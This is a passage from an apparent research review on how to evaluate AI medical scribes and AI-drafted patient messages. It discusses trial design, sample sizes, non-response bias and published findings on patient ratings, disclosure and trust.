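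None of these results came from patients, so the researchers planned to analyze patients' CG-CAHPS surveys. The protocol, UCLA's *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), scores communication from 0 to 100. Its ISRCTN record, last edited on 9 February 2026, lists no results. Several features of the design could make a harmful scribe look harmless.

### What to compare the assistant with

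In UCLA's trial, the control group wrote their notes without AI. Doctors in both groups who normally worked with a human scribe agreed to do without one during the trial, so those in the control group had less help than usual. A clinic that wants to replace human scribes with software would need a control group that keeps its scribes. Patients may differ on whether a microphone bothers them more than a third person in the room.

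Many studies of scribes have weaker comparisons. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies of how scribes affect clinicians' workload and burnout, but the best evidence came from only two randomised trials, one of them UCLA's. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, volunteers from six US health systems answered a survey before they got a scribe and again after 30 days. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of any change would have happened anyway.

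Comparing visits with and without the scribe can also mislead if doctors choose when to use it, as they did in the Singapore study of eye contact. In the Stanford study *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors chose visit by visit.

Doctors who volunteer for an AI scribe differ from those who don't. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compares 125 clinicians in a pilot with 478 others. The pilot group had a higher share of women (66% versus 56%) and of primary care clinicians (27% versus 19%). The researchers gave some clinicians more weight so that the groups matched on characteristics like these. Weighting cannot correct for things nobody recorded, such as how much a doctor enjoys talking to patients.

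Random assignment solves that problem, but only among the people who enter the trial. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the UCLA results, reports that UCLA recruited its doctors through referrals from leaders and emails to whole departments. The comparison between the trial's groups is fair, but it may not apply to a doctor who dislikes the software and has to use it anyway. A health system that plans to make a scribe compulsory should test it with reluctant doctors too.

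### Randomising visits, doctors or practices

An evaluator could toss a coin before every visit to decide whether the doctor uses the scribe. Each doctor would then see some patients with it and some without, which removes differences between doctors from the comparison. But a doctor who has learned to announce examination findings for the software may keep doing so when it is off. A returning patient may also get the scribe on one visit and not on the next, so the evaluator could not measure an effect that builds up over six months. Assigning each patient to one condition for the whole study would make that effect measurable, but doctors could still carry habits from visits with the scribe into visits without it.

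UCLA assigned doctors to groups using covariate-constrained randomisation, which keeps the groups similar. A computer draws up many possible allocations, discards those in which the groups differ too much on chosen characteristics, and picks one of the rest at random. UCLA balanced the groups on the time doctors spent on notes, their burnout scores and how many days a week they saw patients. The groups could still differ by chance in how well the doctors communicated.

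Even when each doctor works under only one condition, colleagues can influence each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* gives some reason to take this seriously. In its first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

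The researchers counted how many of the AI's words each participant reused. Some overlap was inevitable because everyone was talking about complaints, so they also counted the overlap with words the AI had shown to someone in the other group. Participants used 3.00 words per utterance from their own AI and 2.79 from the other group's, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The effect was small, but it appeared in a conversation where nobody was using AI.

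In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams worked on a puzzle while a voice assistant gave them recorded hints. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main elements, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term for it rose by about 6 percentage points, relative to elements the assistant had not just mentioned. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so they cannot show how people would have talked without it. The researchers also did not test whether the interviewer picked up the participants' new words.

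The experiments show that users can carry an AI's language into conversations with other people. They don't show that doctors in the control group would change too, but this is plausible where colleagues share an office and swap advice. Suppose the scribe lowers ratings by 3 points for doctors who use it, and their colleagues in the control group pick up some of the same habits and lose 1 point. The comparison would then show a fall of only 2 points. An evaluator can prevent most of this spillover by assigning whole practices to one group or the other, or can look for it by including some control doctors who don't work near any users. Control doctors should also report any AI they use on their own.

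### Baseline and duration

A baseline is a measurement taken before the assistant is introduced. Suppose average ratings fall from 92 to 90 in the scribe group and from 90 to 89 in the control group. The scribe group ends 1 point ahead even though its ratings fell 1 point more than the control group's, so an evaluator without a baseline would report a benefit.

UCLA planned to adjust for each doctor's scores from the six months before the trial. This is sensible, but those scores may be too noisy to help much. The two-month trial produced 749 surveys, or about three per doctor. At that rate, each doctor would have about nine from the preceding six months. Hays and colleagues had about eight surveys per clinician and could not tell the clinicians apart.

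Two months is also a short time in a relationship. Patients may be uneasy about the microphone at first and then forget about it, or doctors may make a special effort with a new tool and later return to their old habits. If ratings fell by 3 points in the first month and then recovered fully, a six-month study would show an average fall of only half a point. If the fall began in the third month, a two-month study would miss it. An evaluator should run the comparison at least long enough for the hypothesized effect to appear, and report early and late results separately.

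UCLA allowed for a learning period when it measured doctors' time. The main outcome was the change in note-writing time in the second month, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. The patient analysis, however, includes visits from both months.

It also accepts surveys that patients completed up to six months after a visit, so answers could come in until 3 July 2025. But UCLA expected to give the chosen scribe to the whole health system in spring 2025. If it kept to that plan, a control doctor's patient who completed a survey in June may already have had another visit in which the doctor used the scribe. This would add to the problem, noted earlier, that questions about the past six months mix visits with and without a scribe. Asking patients only about the one visit, within a week or two of it, would avoid this.

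### Who answers

The evaluator should invite every eligible patient of every doctor in the trial, including patients who refused the recording. UCLA's doctors had to ask for verbal consent, and the health system tracked refusals. Patients who refuse may be the ones whose relationship with their doctor has suffered, perhaps because the request made them wonder who would hear the conversation. Excluding them from the scribe group would make the scribe look better, since nobody can identify and exclude the control patients who would have refused.

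UCLA limited its patient analysis to visits in English because it had not checked how well the scribes translated. That is a reasonable precaution for the notes, but the results will not apply to patients who speak to their doctor in another language. For them, a scribe could make an already difficult conversation harder.

The 749 completed surveys came from 36,235 eligible visits, about one for every 48. The protocol does not give the number of surveys sent, so the response rate may be much higher than this. A low rate becomes a problem for the comparison if the scribe changes which kinds of patients answer.

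The next example uses invented figures. Each group has 1,000 patients. Contented patients would rate communication at 95 and discontented ones at 60.

| | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Contented patients | 800 | 700 |
| Discontented patients | 200 | 300 |
| True average rating | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| Contented patients who answer | 240 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Discontented patients who answer | 60 (30%) | 45 (15%) |
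| Average in the survey | 88.0 | 88.8 |

The scribe lowers the true average by 3.5 points, but the survey shows a small improvement. This could happen if patients who disliked the recording were less likely to answer because they were reluctant to give the clinic more information about themselves. Annoyed patients may instead be more eager to answer, which would bias the survey the other way.

Comparing response rates, which are 30% without the scribe and 25.5% with it, would give only a hint, because a gap of that size could have many causes. Adjusting for age, education and health would not help if discontented patients resemble the others in those respects. It would be better to telephone a random sample of the people who did not answer and ask them two or three of the same questions. The evaluator can also calculate how bad the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion.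 If 30% of each group answer and their averages are equal, the patients who did not answer in the scribe group would have to score about 2.9 points lower than those in the control group for the scribe group's overall average to be 2 points lower.

### How many surveys a verdict needs

The UCLA researchers planned a conventional test of whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the researchers cannot conclude that the scribe is harmless, because a small study will often miss a real difference.

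A non-inferiority test is designed for this question. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, the largest worsening that would be acceptable, and then tests whether the data rule out anything worse. Suppose the margin is 2 points and ratings are 0.5 points lower with the scribe. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 0.7, the scribe passes, since the bottom of the interval is above −2. If it runs from −4 to 3, the scribe fails because the data are too imprecise to rule out a drop of more than 2 points, even though the difference is not statistically significant.

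Setting the margin requires a judgement about patients that statistics cannot supply. If a patient changes one of the four answers on the communication score from "always" to "usually", that patient's score falls by about 8 points. The average would therefore fall by 2 points if about one patient in four made this change. Some practices might find that unacceptable.

The number of surveys depends on the margin and several assumptions. The values below are illustrative, and an evaluator should replace them with local figures.

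| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 15 points |
| Non-inferiority margin | 2 points |
| Chance of passing a scribe that lowers the average by exactly 2 points | 2.5% (one-sided test) |
| Chance of passing a scribe that changes nothing (power) | 90% |
| Surveys per clinician | 20 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.05 |

If every answer were independent, the number of surveys needed in each group would be:

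*n* = 2 × 15² × (1.960 + 1.282)² / 2² ≈ 1,183

The figure 1.960 comes from the 2.5% risk, and 1.282 comes from the 90% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many surveys.

However, answers about the same doctor are not independent. Twenty patients of one unusually warm doctor will tend to give high ratings, so they provide less information than patients of 20 different doctors. Statisticians call this clustering. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the answers are. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation lies between clinicians and the other 95% among the patients of each clinician. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the number of surveys:

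design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs 1,183 × 1.95, or about 2,307 surveys, which means 116 clinicians with 20 surveys each. Doubling the surveys per clinician to 40 would reduce the number of clinicians needed only to 88 per group.

The choice between visits, clinicians and practices greatly affects the sample size needed. For practices, the table's figures are based on five clinicians per practice and a correlation of 0.01 between answers about different clinicians in the same practice.

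| What the evaluator randomises | Design effect | Surveys per group | Clinicians in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 0.95 | 1,124 | 113, each working both ways |
| Clinicians | 1.95 | 2,307 | 232 |
| Practices | 2.75 | 3,254 | 330 |

Randomising practices instead of individual clinicians keeps those with the assistant from influencing colleagues without it, but requires about 40% more clinicians. The larger sample is worthwhile if the assistant changes habits that colleagues share, such as how a team words its messages, but it may not be for a scribe in a practice where doctors rarely see each other at work.

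The UCLA study had 238 doctors, close to the 232 in the table, but only 749 surveys instead of more than 4,600. A third of the doctors were in the control group. If the surveys divide in the same proportion and the other assumptions above hold, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 2.4 points on either side of the result, so even identical averages in the two groups would not rule out a fall of 2 points. A harmless scribe would have only about a 37% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. Adjusting for baseline scores and patients' characteristics may narrow the interval somewhat, but uneven numbers of surveys per doctor would widen it.

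UCLA did plan to account for clustering when calculating uncertainty. Treating all surveys as independent would make the intervals too narrow, by about 30% in the example with 20 surveys per clinician. The evaluator might then pass a scribe on evidence that doesn't justify it.

### How low use hides harm

Doctors in the UCLA trial who were assigned a scribe used it in a minority of visits, 33.5% in the DAX group and 29.5% in the Nabla group. UCLA planned an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares doctors by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the scribe. This keeps the random groups intact, but the results for the scribe groups include the roughly two thirds of visits that had no scribe.

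Suppose patients rate visits with a scribe 3 points lower and the other visits are unaffected. The average would fall by 0.335 × 3, or about 1 point, for DAX and by 0.295 × 3, or about 0.9 points, for Nabla. Both falls are within a margin of 2 points, even though the fall in visits with a scribe exceeds it. With UCLA's number of surveys, the planned test would have about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

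A larger study would not solve the problem. The next table shows the chance that the same scribe passes a non-inferiority test in a trial with 116 clinicians per group and 20 surveys per clinician. The levels of use in the table come from real settings. Doctors in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* (2025) used the software in 55% of 17,428 visits, and use varied widely between doctors. In the emergency departments studied in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 16% of visits had at least one AI-written note.

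| Share of visits with the scribe | Fall in the group's average | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 points | Less than 0.1% |
| 55% | 1.7 points | 8% |
| 32% (UCLA's two scribes together) | 0.9 points | 40% |
| 16% | 0.5 points | 69% |

The less doctors use the scribe, the safer it appears, because low use makes both harms and benefits harder to detect. This puts the product at a disadvantage in a trial designed to prove a benefit, but helps it in one designed to rule out harm. A company or hospital could get a reassuring result by testing an assistant that hardly anyone turns on.

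The intention-to-treat result still correctly measures how patients were affected when their doctors had access to the scribe and used it this much. It becomes misleading when a health system treats it as a forecast. If use rose from 32% of visits to 90% after the roll-out, a 0.9-point fall could become a 2.7-point fall.

An evaluator can try to estimate the effect in recorded visits by dividing the difference in ratings between the groups by the difference in use. If the group with the assistant has ratings 0.95 points lower and use of 31.5%, compared with zero use in the control group, the estimate is −0.95 / 0.315, or about −3 points. Hohenstein and colleagues used this method for smart replies. The division increases the uncertainty by the same factor, so an interval of 1.2 points either side of the original result becomes 3.8 points either side, and the true effect could be anything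 from a fall of 6.8 points to a gain of 0.8.

The calculation also assumes that access to the scribe affects patients only in the visits where the doctor uses it. This may be false, because doctors with a scribe reported less exhaustion in the UCLA results, and a less tired doctor may be kinder to every patient. Suppose ratings fall by 3 points in recorded visits but rise by 1 point in the others. The group's average would fall by only 0.26 points, and dividing by 0.315 would give an estimate of −0.8. The evaluator would miss most of the harm to patients in the recorded visits.

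Even when the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to the visits in which doctors chose to use the scribe. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, doctors used the scribe in most consultations, but not when they forgot, had technical problems or carried out a procedure. If a doctor also leaves it off for conversations about abuse or suicidal thoughts, that doctor's visits will provide no evidence about how it affects those conversations.

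Comparing frequent users with everyone else gives up the benefit of randomisation, although it is simpler. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports the largest time savings among clinicians who used the software in more than half of their visits. Using the software more may save more time, or the clinicians who gain most from it may keep using it. UCLA's plan to analyse the half of its doctors who used the scribe most has the same weakness when the outcome is patients' ratings.

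It is better to increase use of the assistant before the trial starts, through training and a few weeks of practice, than to shrink the margin in proportion to use. If only 31.5% of visits are recorded, ruling out a 2-point fall in those visits requires ruling out a 0.63-point fall in the group's average. That would take about 1,160 clinicians per group instead of 116.

### Harm inside a good average

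A scribe could pass a sound test and still badly harm some patients. If 90% of patients rate their doctor 1 point higher and 10% rate the doctor 15 points lower, the average falls by only 0.6 points. That 10% might be people with a stigmatised illness, or people who have had trouble with the authorities and dislike being recorded.

UCLA planned separate analyses for new appointments, visits to a patient's usual doctor, male and female doctors, generalists and specialists, doctors with low earlier scores, and frequent users of the scribe. None divides patients by age, ethnicity, education or health. The main analysis adjusts for these characteristics, which makes the groups more comparable but does not show whether the scribe affects older or sicker patients differently.

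UCLA would also struggle to detect harm to a small group with so few surveys. A group that makes up a tenth of respondents would have about 75 surveys, and the confidence interval for the scribe's effect would extend about 7 points in either direction. Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If six independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 26%. UCLA is therefore right to treat its subgroup results as exploratory. An evaluator who is worried about a particular group should name it beforehand and recruit enough of its members to get a clear answer.

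Combining products can hide harm in the same way. UCLA planned to merge the two scribe groups for its main result because it did not expect the scribes to affect patients differently. Merging gives the analysis more surveys, but if one scribe lowered ratings by 3 points and the other raised them by 1, the merged result would be a fall of about 1 point. UCLA also planned to compare the three groups separately, and a hospital choosing between the products would need that comparison more than the merged result.

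### Using answers from both people

So far the outcome has been one person's rating. If both people in a relationship answer, the evaluator can use the actor–partner interdependence model, which psychologists developed for data from pairs. It estimates how something about a person affects that person's own answers (the actor effect) and the other person's answers (the partner effect).

Consider managers and employees who may each use AI to draft their messages to one another. Let *M* be 1 if the manager uses AI and 0 if not, and let *E* be the same for the employee. With invented numbers, the model might be:

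employee's trust in the manager = 70 + 1 × *E* − 4 × *M*

manager's trust in the employee = 72 + 3 × *M* − 2 × *E*

The manager's use of AI raises the manager's own trust by 3 (the actor effect), perhaps because exchanges become less stressful. It lowers the employee's trust by 4 (the partner effect). The equations give four possible results.

| Who uses AI | Employee's trust | Manager's trust | Average of the pair |
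|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Manager only | 66 | 75 | 70.5 |
| Employee only | 71 | 70 | 70.5 |
| Both | 67 | 73 | 70 |

Looking only at the pair's average would show almost no change, and asking only managers about their own use would show an improvement. The harm is to the other person in the pair, so it appears only in the partner effect.

To estimate these effects, the evaluator should randomly decide, separately for each person, who may use the assistant. If managers chose for themselves, those with already strained relationships might be the most eager to let AI write for them, and the strain would look like an effect of the AI. The analysis should also allow for correlation between the two answers from a pair, because a bad week can lower both people's ratings. If one manager has several employees in the study, the analysis must also account for clustering by manager.

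This version of the model adds the two people's effects. But an employee who also drafts with AI may mind the manager's use less. Adding a term for pairs in which both people use AI would test this, although estimating it precisely would take many more pairs.

With a medical scribe the model is simpler, because only the doctor uses the software. Its effect on the doctor's answers is the actor effect, and its effect on the patient's answers is the partner effect. UCLA collected information from both sides but analyzed the doctors' exhaustion scores and the patients' ratings separately. Linking the two could show whether the patients of doctors who became less exhausted also felt better listened to. Any such link would only be a correlation, because UCLA randomly assigned only the scribes.

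## What studies of clinicians and patients have found

The registry record of the UCLA trial lists no results from patients. Evidence on how patients experience AI scribes comes mainly from studies in which doctors chose when to use one. Patients in these studies rated their doctors' listening about the same or slightly higher with the scribe. Interviews with doctors and surveys of patients suggest that some people say less when software is recording them, a drawback these ratings don't capture.

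### Patients' ratings with and without a scribe

The most favourable comparison comes from 14 emergency departments run by Inova Health System in the United States. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for "Doctors took the time to listen" after visits with a scribe, compared with 76.6% after other visits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.1 to 8.6 percentage points.

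Patients also rated how likely they were to recommend the clinician. With the scribe, 77.6% gave the top rating, compared with 75.0% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a gain of 6.3, so the true gain could be as large as the one for listening.

Every clinician who used the scribe also had visits without it, so the researchers could compare each clinician's two kinds of visit. The gap in listening was almost the same (5.3 points), so a greater tendency among better listeners to use the software does not fully explain it. The main weakness is that clinicians chose which visits to use the scribe for. The typical user used it for about one note in six, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have left it off for resuscitations, intoxicated patients and sensitive disclosures.

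Ratings could be higher with the scribe simply because it was used in easier visits. Suppose, hypothetically, that 85% of patients give the top rating after easy visits and 70% after difficult ones, with or without the scribe. If 80% of the scribe visits but only 44% of the others are easy, the overall rates are 82.0% and 76.6%, which match the published figures even though the scribe has no effect. Such strong selection would be surprising, because the two groups of visits were similar in urgency and in how patients arrived, but weaker selection could still explain part of the gap.

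The researchers also found that each extra minute of recording was associated with about 5% higher odds of a top rating for listening. This adds little further support, because patients who get more of a doctor's time would probably feel more listened to anyway.

The difference was smaller in outpatient clinics. In *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026) used surveys from 8,120 patients of Emory, an academic health system in Atlanta, to compare patients whose clinicians used a scribe with patients who had standard visits, on six aspects of the visit. Patients in the scribe group were more satisfied with the time they had spent with the clinician (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.26). If 70% of patients were satisfied without the scribe, that ratio would mean about 72.5% with it.

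Patel and colleagues found no detectable difference in the other five aspects, which included communication and the clinician's attention. In their conclusion, they describe the one improvement as perceived attention, although the survey had a separate question about attention. The improvement may also be due to chance, because its *p* value was 0.033 and a common correction for testing six outcomes requires a value below about 0.008. The main weakness is again that nobody assigned the scribe at random, so the clinicians who used it, or the visits they used it for, may have differed from the rest.

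Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 volunteer clinicians in a Hawaiian medical group for three months. They asked patients whether the clinician had listened carefully and compared the answers with those from before the pilot. Among the 45 clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, the share of patients answering "Yes, definitely" rose from 92.6% to 93.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

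This result is somewhat reassuring because it makes a large average loss unlikely. A rough calculation from about 6,200 surveys, ignoring clustering, gives a range for the true change from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 1.9. But the study had no control group, so an unrelated improvement at the clinics could have hidden some harm. Scores were also close to the maximum, and the researchers did not record how many patients refused the scribe. Clinicians' average rating of their own ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5, although their patients' ratings barely changed.

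Surveys of patients about the scribe itself produce more favorable results but less information about the relationship. For *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe. About 70% found it helpful, and 18.9% did not want the clinician to use it again. The survey had no comparison group and no questions about trust, communication or privacy. It also did not collect the 18.9%'s reasons, which would have been the most useful information for detecting harm.

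*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of surveyed patients in an Australian hospital trial said their clinician spent more time talking directly to them than at earlier visits. The figure comes from only 22 surveys, although clinicians used the scribe in 7,499 consultations. Doctors handed out the survey link themselves and may have offered it mostly to patients who seemed pleased. Patients also had to rely on memory to compare the visit with earlier ones.

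### What patients may hold back

In autumn 2024, researchers in Toronto interviewed 17 family doctors who had used scribes. Their study, *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, appeared in November 2026. Ten of the doctors said they listened more actively or engaged more with patients. One said it was now possible to "schmooze" during the visit because the software took the notes.

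Seven of the 17 also suspected the scribe made some patients reconsider what to disclose. One patient agreed to the recording and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another did not want a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought this patient objected to anyone else forming an opinion of him, in which case better data security would not have changed his mind.

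The doctors also began to say things for the scribe to record, as well as for the patient to hear. When a patient pointed and said "it hurts here", one doctor would reply with the name of the spot on the knee, because the microphone could not pick up a gesture. Ten doctors thought this narration helped patients understand the examination. It could also be awkward, for example when a doctor listed all the signs of illness that were absent. Doctors kept some thoughts out of the conversation. One told a patient that her lump needed further investigation, and waited until later to record how worrying it was.

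Five doctors said that they remembered patients less well when they hadn't written the notes themselves. One used to recall last month's visit within 15 seconds of opening the old note, but could not with the scribe's notes. A patient might see more of her doctor's face during one visit and then have to repeat her story at the next. Surveys sent soon after a single appointment would miss the repetition.

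The researchers interviewed no patients, so the study shows what doctors noticed or guessed. They shadowed five of the doctors but left the room whenever a patient declined to be observed or a doctor decided not to use the scribe. They therefore missed some of the visits in which patients were most likely to be uneasy. Most of the doctors were satisfied with their scribes, which makes their reports of problems more credible, but the study left out doctors who had rejected the software from the start.

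Patients' own predictions are consistent with this. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, researchers at New York University surveyed 103 patients who reported having had a visit where a scribe was used. About three quarters were comfortable with their doctor using one. The table shows how many expected to censor themselves on particular subjects.

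| Subject | Patients likely to censor what they say |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 35.0% |
| Sexual health | 40.8% |
| Illicit activity | 51.5% |

These figures probably overstate how much patients hold back, because a survey question about illicit activity and recording draws attention to a risk that a patient in pain may not think about. Some patients would also hide such things from a doctor who typed notes. But the order of the subjects makes sense, and 77.7% of the patients wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

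Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) questioned 55 people in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*. Of the 54 who answered the questions about attitudes, 29.6% said they would be less open about their concerns if the doctor used an AI scribe, and 44.4% disagreed. A third expected the consultation to feel less personal. The sample is small, and many of the patients had never heard of AI scribes. Fractures are also less sensitive than many of the problems people take to a family doctor.

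What doctors tell patients about the scribe affects whether they consent. In the New York study, 81.6% of patients agreed to it after a brief description, but only 55.3% agreed after a fuller one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. A clinic could therefore raise its consent rate by explaining less, but some patients would then agree to something they would refuse if they knew more. Fuller explanations also take time. One Toronto doctor needed two to five minutes to introduce the scribe to new patients, in appointments of 10 to 15 minutes.

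### Better eye contact and less disclosure in the same visit

An AI scribe can improve eye contact by giving the doctor less to do in the room, but in the same visit it can also reduce what the patient discloses, because disclosure depends partly on who might hear or read her words afterwards. A patient may feel that her doctor is giving her full attention and still not want a software company to have a recording of what she says about her drinking.

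*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with eight psychiatrists and four trained people who had played patients in a simulation in Dubai. One played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who picked at her dress. She said that psychiatrists using the scribe noticed the first time she did it, while those who typed took longer. The study could not have detected whether a scribe makes patients hold things back, because the simulated patients were reciting invented histories and had no secrets to protect.

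Typing can also discourage patients from talking. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,893 patients at the University of California, Davis, before it introduced a scribe. In 23% of the relevant comments, patients complained that note-taking on the computer felt impersonal or distracted the doctor. One patient described slowing down or stopping until the doctor had finished typing. A scribe might therefore help patients talk about ordinary problems but make them more guarded about a few sensitive ones.

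An average satisfaction score would miss this, as the invented figures below show. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have something sensitive to tell the doctor. They rate the doctor's listening from 0 to 100.

| | Nothing sensitive (900 patients) | Something sensitive (100 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating without the scribe | 88 | 88 | 88.0 |
| Average rating with the scribe | 90 | 84 | 89.4 |
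| Tell the doctor without the scribe | Not applicable | 60 | 60 |
| Tell the doctor with the scribe | Not applicable | 40 | 40 |

In this example, the average rating rises by 1.4 points, although 20 fewer people tell the doctor what is wrong. Patients with something sensitive to discuss give lower ratings, but they are too few to lower the average. In practice, their ratings might not fall.

Doctors' tact makes the effect harder to study. Some of the Toronto doctors didn't mention the scribe at appointments they expected to be stressful. A study like the one in the emergency departments would count those appointments as visits without the scribe. If distressed patients give lower ratings, this would make the scribe look better than it is. It would also make the scribe look worse on disclosure, because the patients with the most to disclose would all be in the group without it. Random assignment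 is therefore even more necessary for comparing disclosure fairly than for comparing ratings.

### AI-drafted replies in experiments

Readers tend to like the replies that AI drafts for doctors to send to patients, but not being told that AI wrote them. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested this with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System. Participants read invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the replies, which were labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled.

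On a five-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher than doctors' replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for readers felt. Labeling a reply as AI-written rather than human-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points, whether AI or a doctor had written it. The researchers found no interaction between author and label, so the two effects can be added. An honestly labeled AI reply would therefore score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than an honestly labeled doctor's reply.

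The evidence for that advantage comes from only six replies, one by a doctor and one by AI to each of three messages. GPT-3.5 is also out of date, and a current model might write better replies. The effect of the label depends less on the model, though it may have changed as patients have become used to AI.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used a much wider range of texts, with 65 real questions from an online medical forum. Each of 1,454 participants imagined being the patient and read one reply, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT. The table shows how much they trusted the reply on a scale of 1 to 5.

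| | Doctor wrote the reply | ChatGPT wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Readers told that a doctor wrote it | 3.12 | 3.94 |
| Readers told that a chatbot wrote it | 2.76 | 3.58 |

Participants trusted ChatGPT's replies 0.82 points more than doctors' replies, regardless of how the replies were labeled. Labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered trust by 0.36 points, whoever had written it. Ratings of empathy followed the same pattern. Coders who did not know who had written the replies found more reassurance and validation in ChatGPT's, and thought the doctors' sounded much more rushed.

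The doctors on the forum were answering strangers, however, whereas a patient's own doctor could mention last month's test or a sick husband. Participants also rated their trust in the reply, not in the person who sent it. The final sample excluded about 40% of those recruited, who had failed checks such as correctly naming the supposed author, so the label may have less effect on less attentive readers.

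Other experiments have asked people to judge the doctor instead of the message. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Mentioning administrative use, the closest of the three to an AI scribe, lowered average ratings of trustworthiness from 3.88 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and of empathy from 4.00 to 3.80. These effects are small, but they came from a single statement about what might be paperwork.

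*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,030 people evaluated advertisements for doctors who said either that they used AI for diagnosis and treatment or that they never did. Participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Every advertisement mentioned AI use, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for doctors who rule out AI rather than a penalty for those who use it. The difference was larger among people under 45. The researchers had not planned that analysis, but it gives little support to the idea that the penalty will disappear as a generation familiar with AI grows older.

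It is unclear how much patients care about what the AI does. When researchers ask directly, people distinguish sharply between uses. In the New York study, 63.1% of patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes but only 30.1% with AI helping to make a diagnosis. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that 62.8% of 524 American adults trusted a diagnosis most when a doctor made it without AI. Yet the 2025 advertisement experiment found no significant difference between administrative, diagnostic and therapeutic use. People who see only the word "AI" in an advertisement may not think about what it is for.

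### Real patients and their own clinicians

The people in these experiments were judging doctors they had never met, and patients may react differently to a doctor they know. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, focus group participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI. Some would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Those who had known their doctors for a long time based their trust on that experience, whatever tools the doctor used. But the participants were predicting their own reactions, and the labelled experiments in the section on disclosure suggest that people do this poorly.

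Research on AI-drafted replies in ordinary care has focused on clinicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts, most of which used simulated messages or old ones with the patients' identities removed. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited almost all the ones they used. One pilot described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* gave drafts to 162 clinicians, who used 20% of them on average. The clinicians reported a lower workload but did not reply faster. The pilot did not measure what their patients thought.

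The experiments cannot predict how patients will feel about their own doctors' replies, because participants read texts that were almost or entirely unedited, whereas clinicians can change a draft before a real patient sees it. A hurried doctor might cut the sympathetic sentences that participants liked, or a careful one might add something personal. Which disclosure is accurate also depends on how much the doctor edits. When Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their participants to rank five disclosures, the most popular described the message as written by the doctor "with the support of automated tools". That wording would be accurate if the doctor had rewritten the draft, but misleading if the doctor had sent it without reading it.

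In CLEAR, the messaging system introduced in the first section, AI instead summarises patients' concerns for the clinician, who still answers them. Gong and colleagues found that patients could work out at home what they had not understood, rather than during a consultation of a few minutes. Clinicians said they needed less preparation. Because the summaries were stored, patients who saw several clinicians also did not have to retell their story each time.

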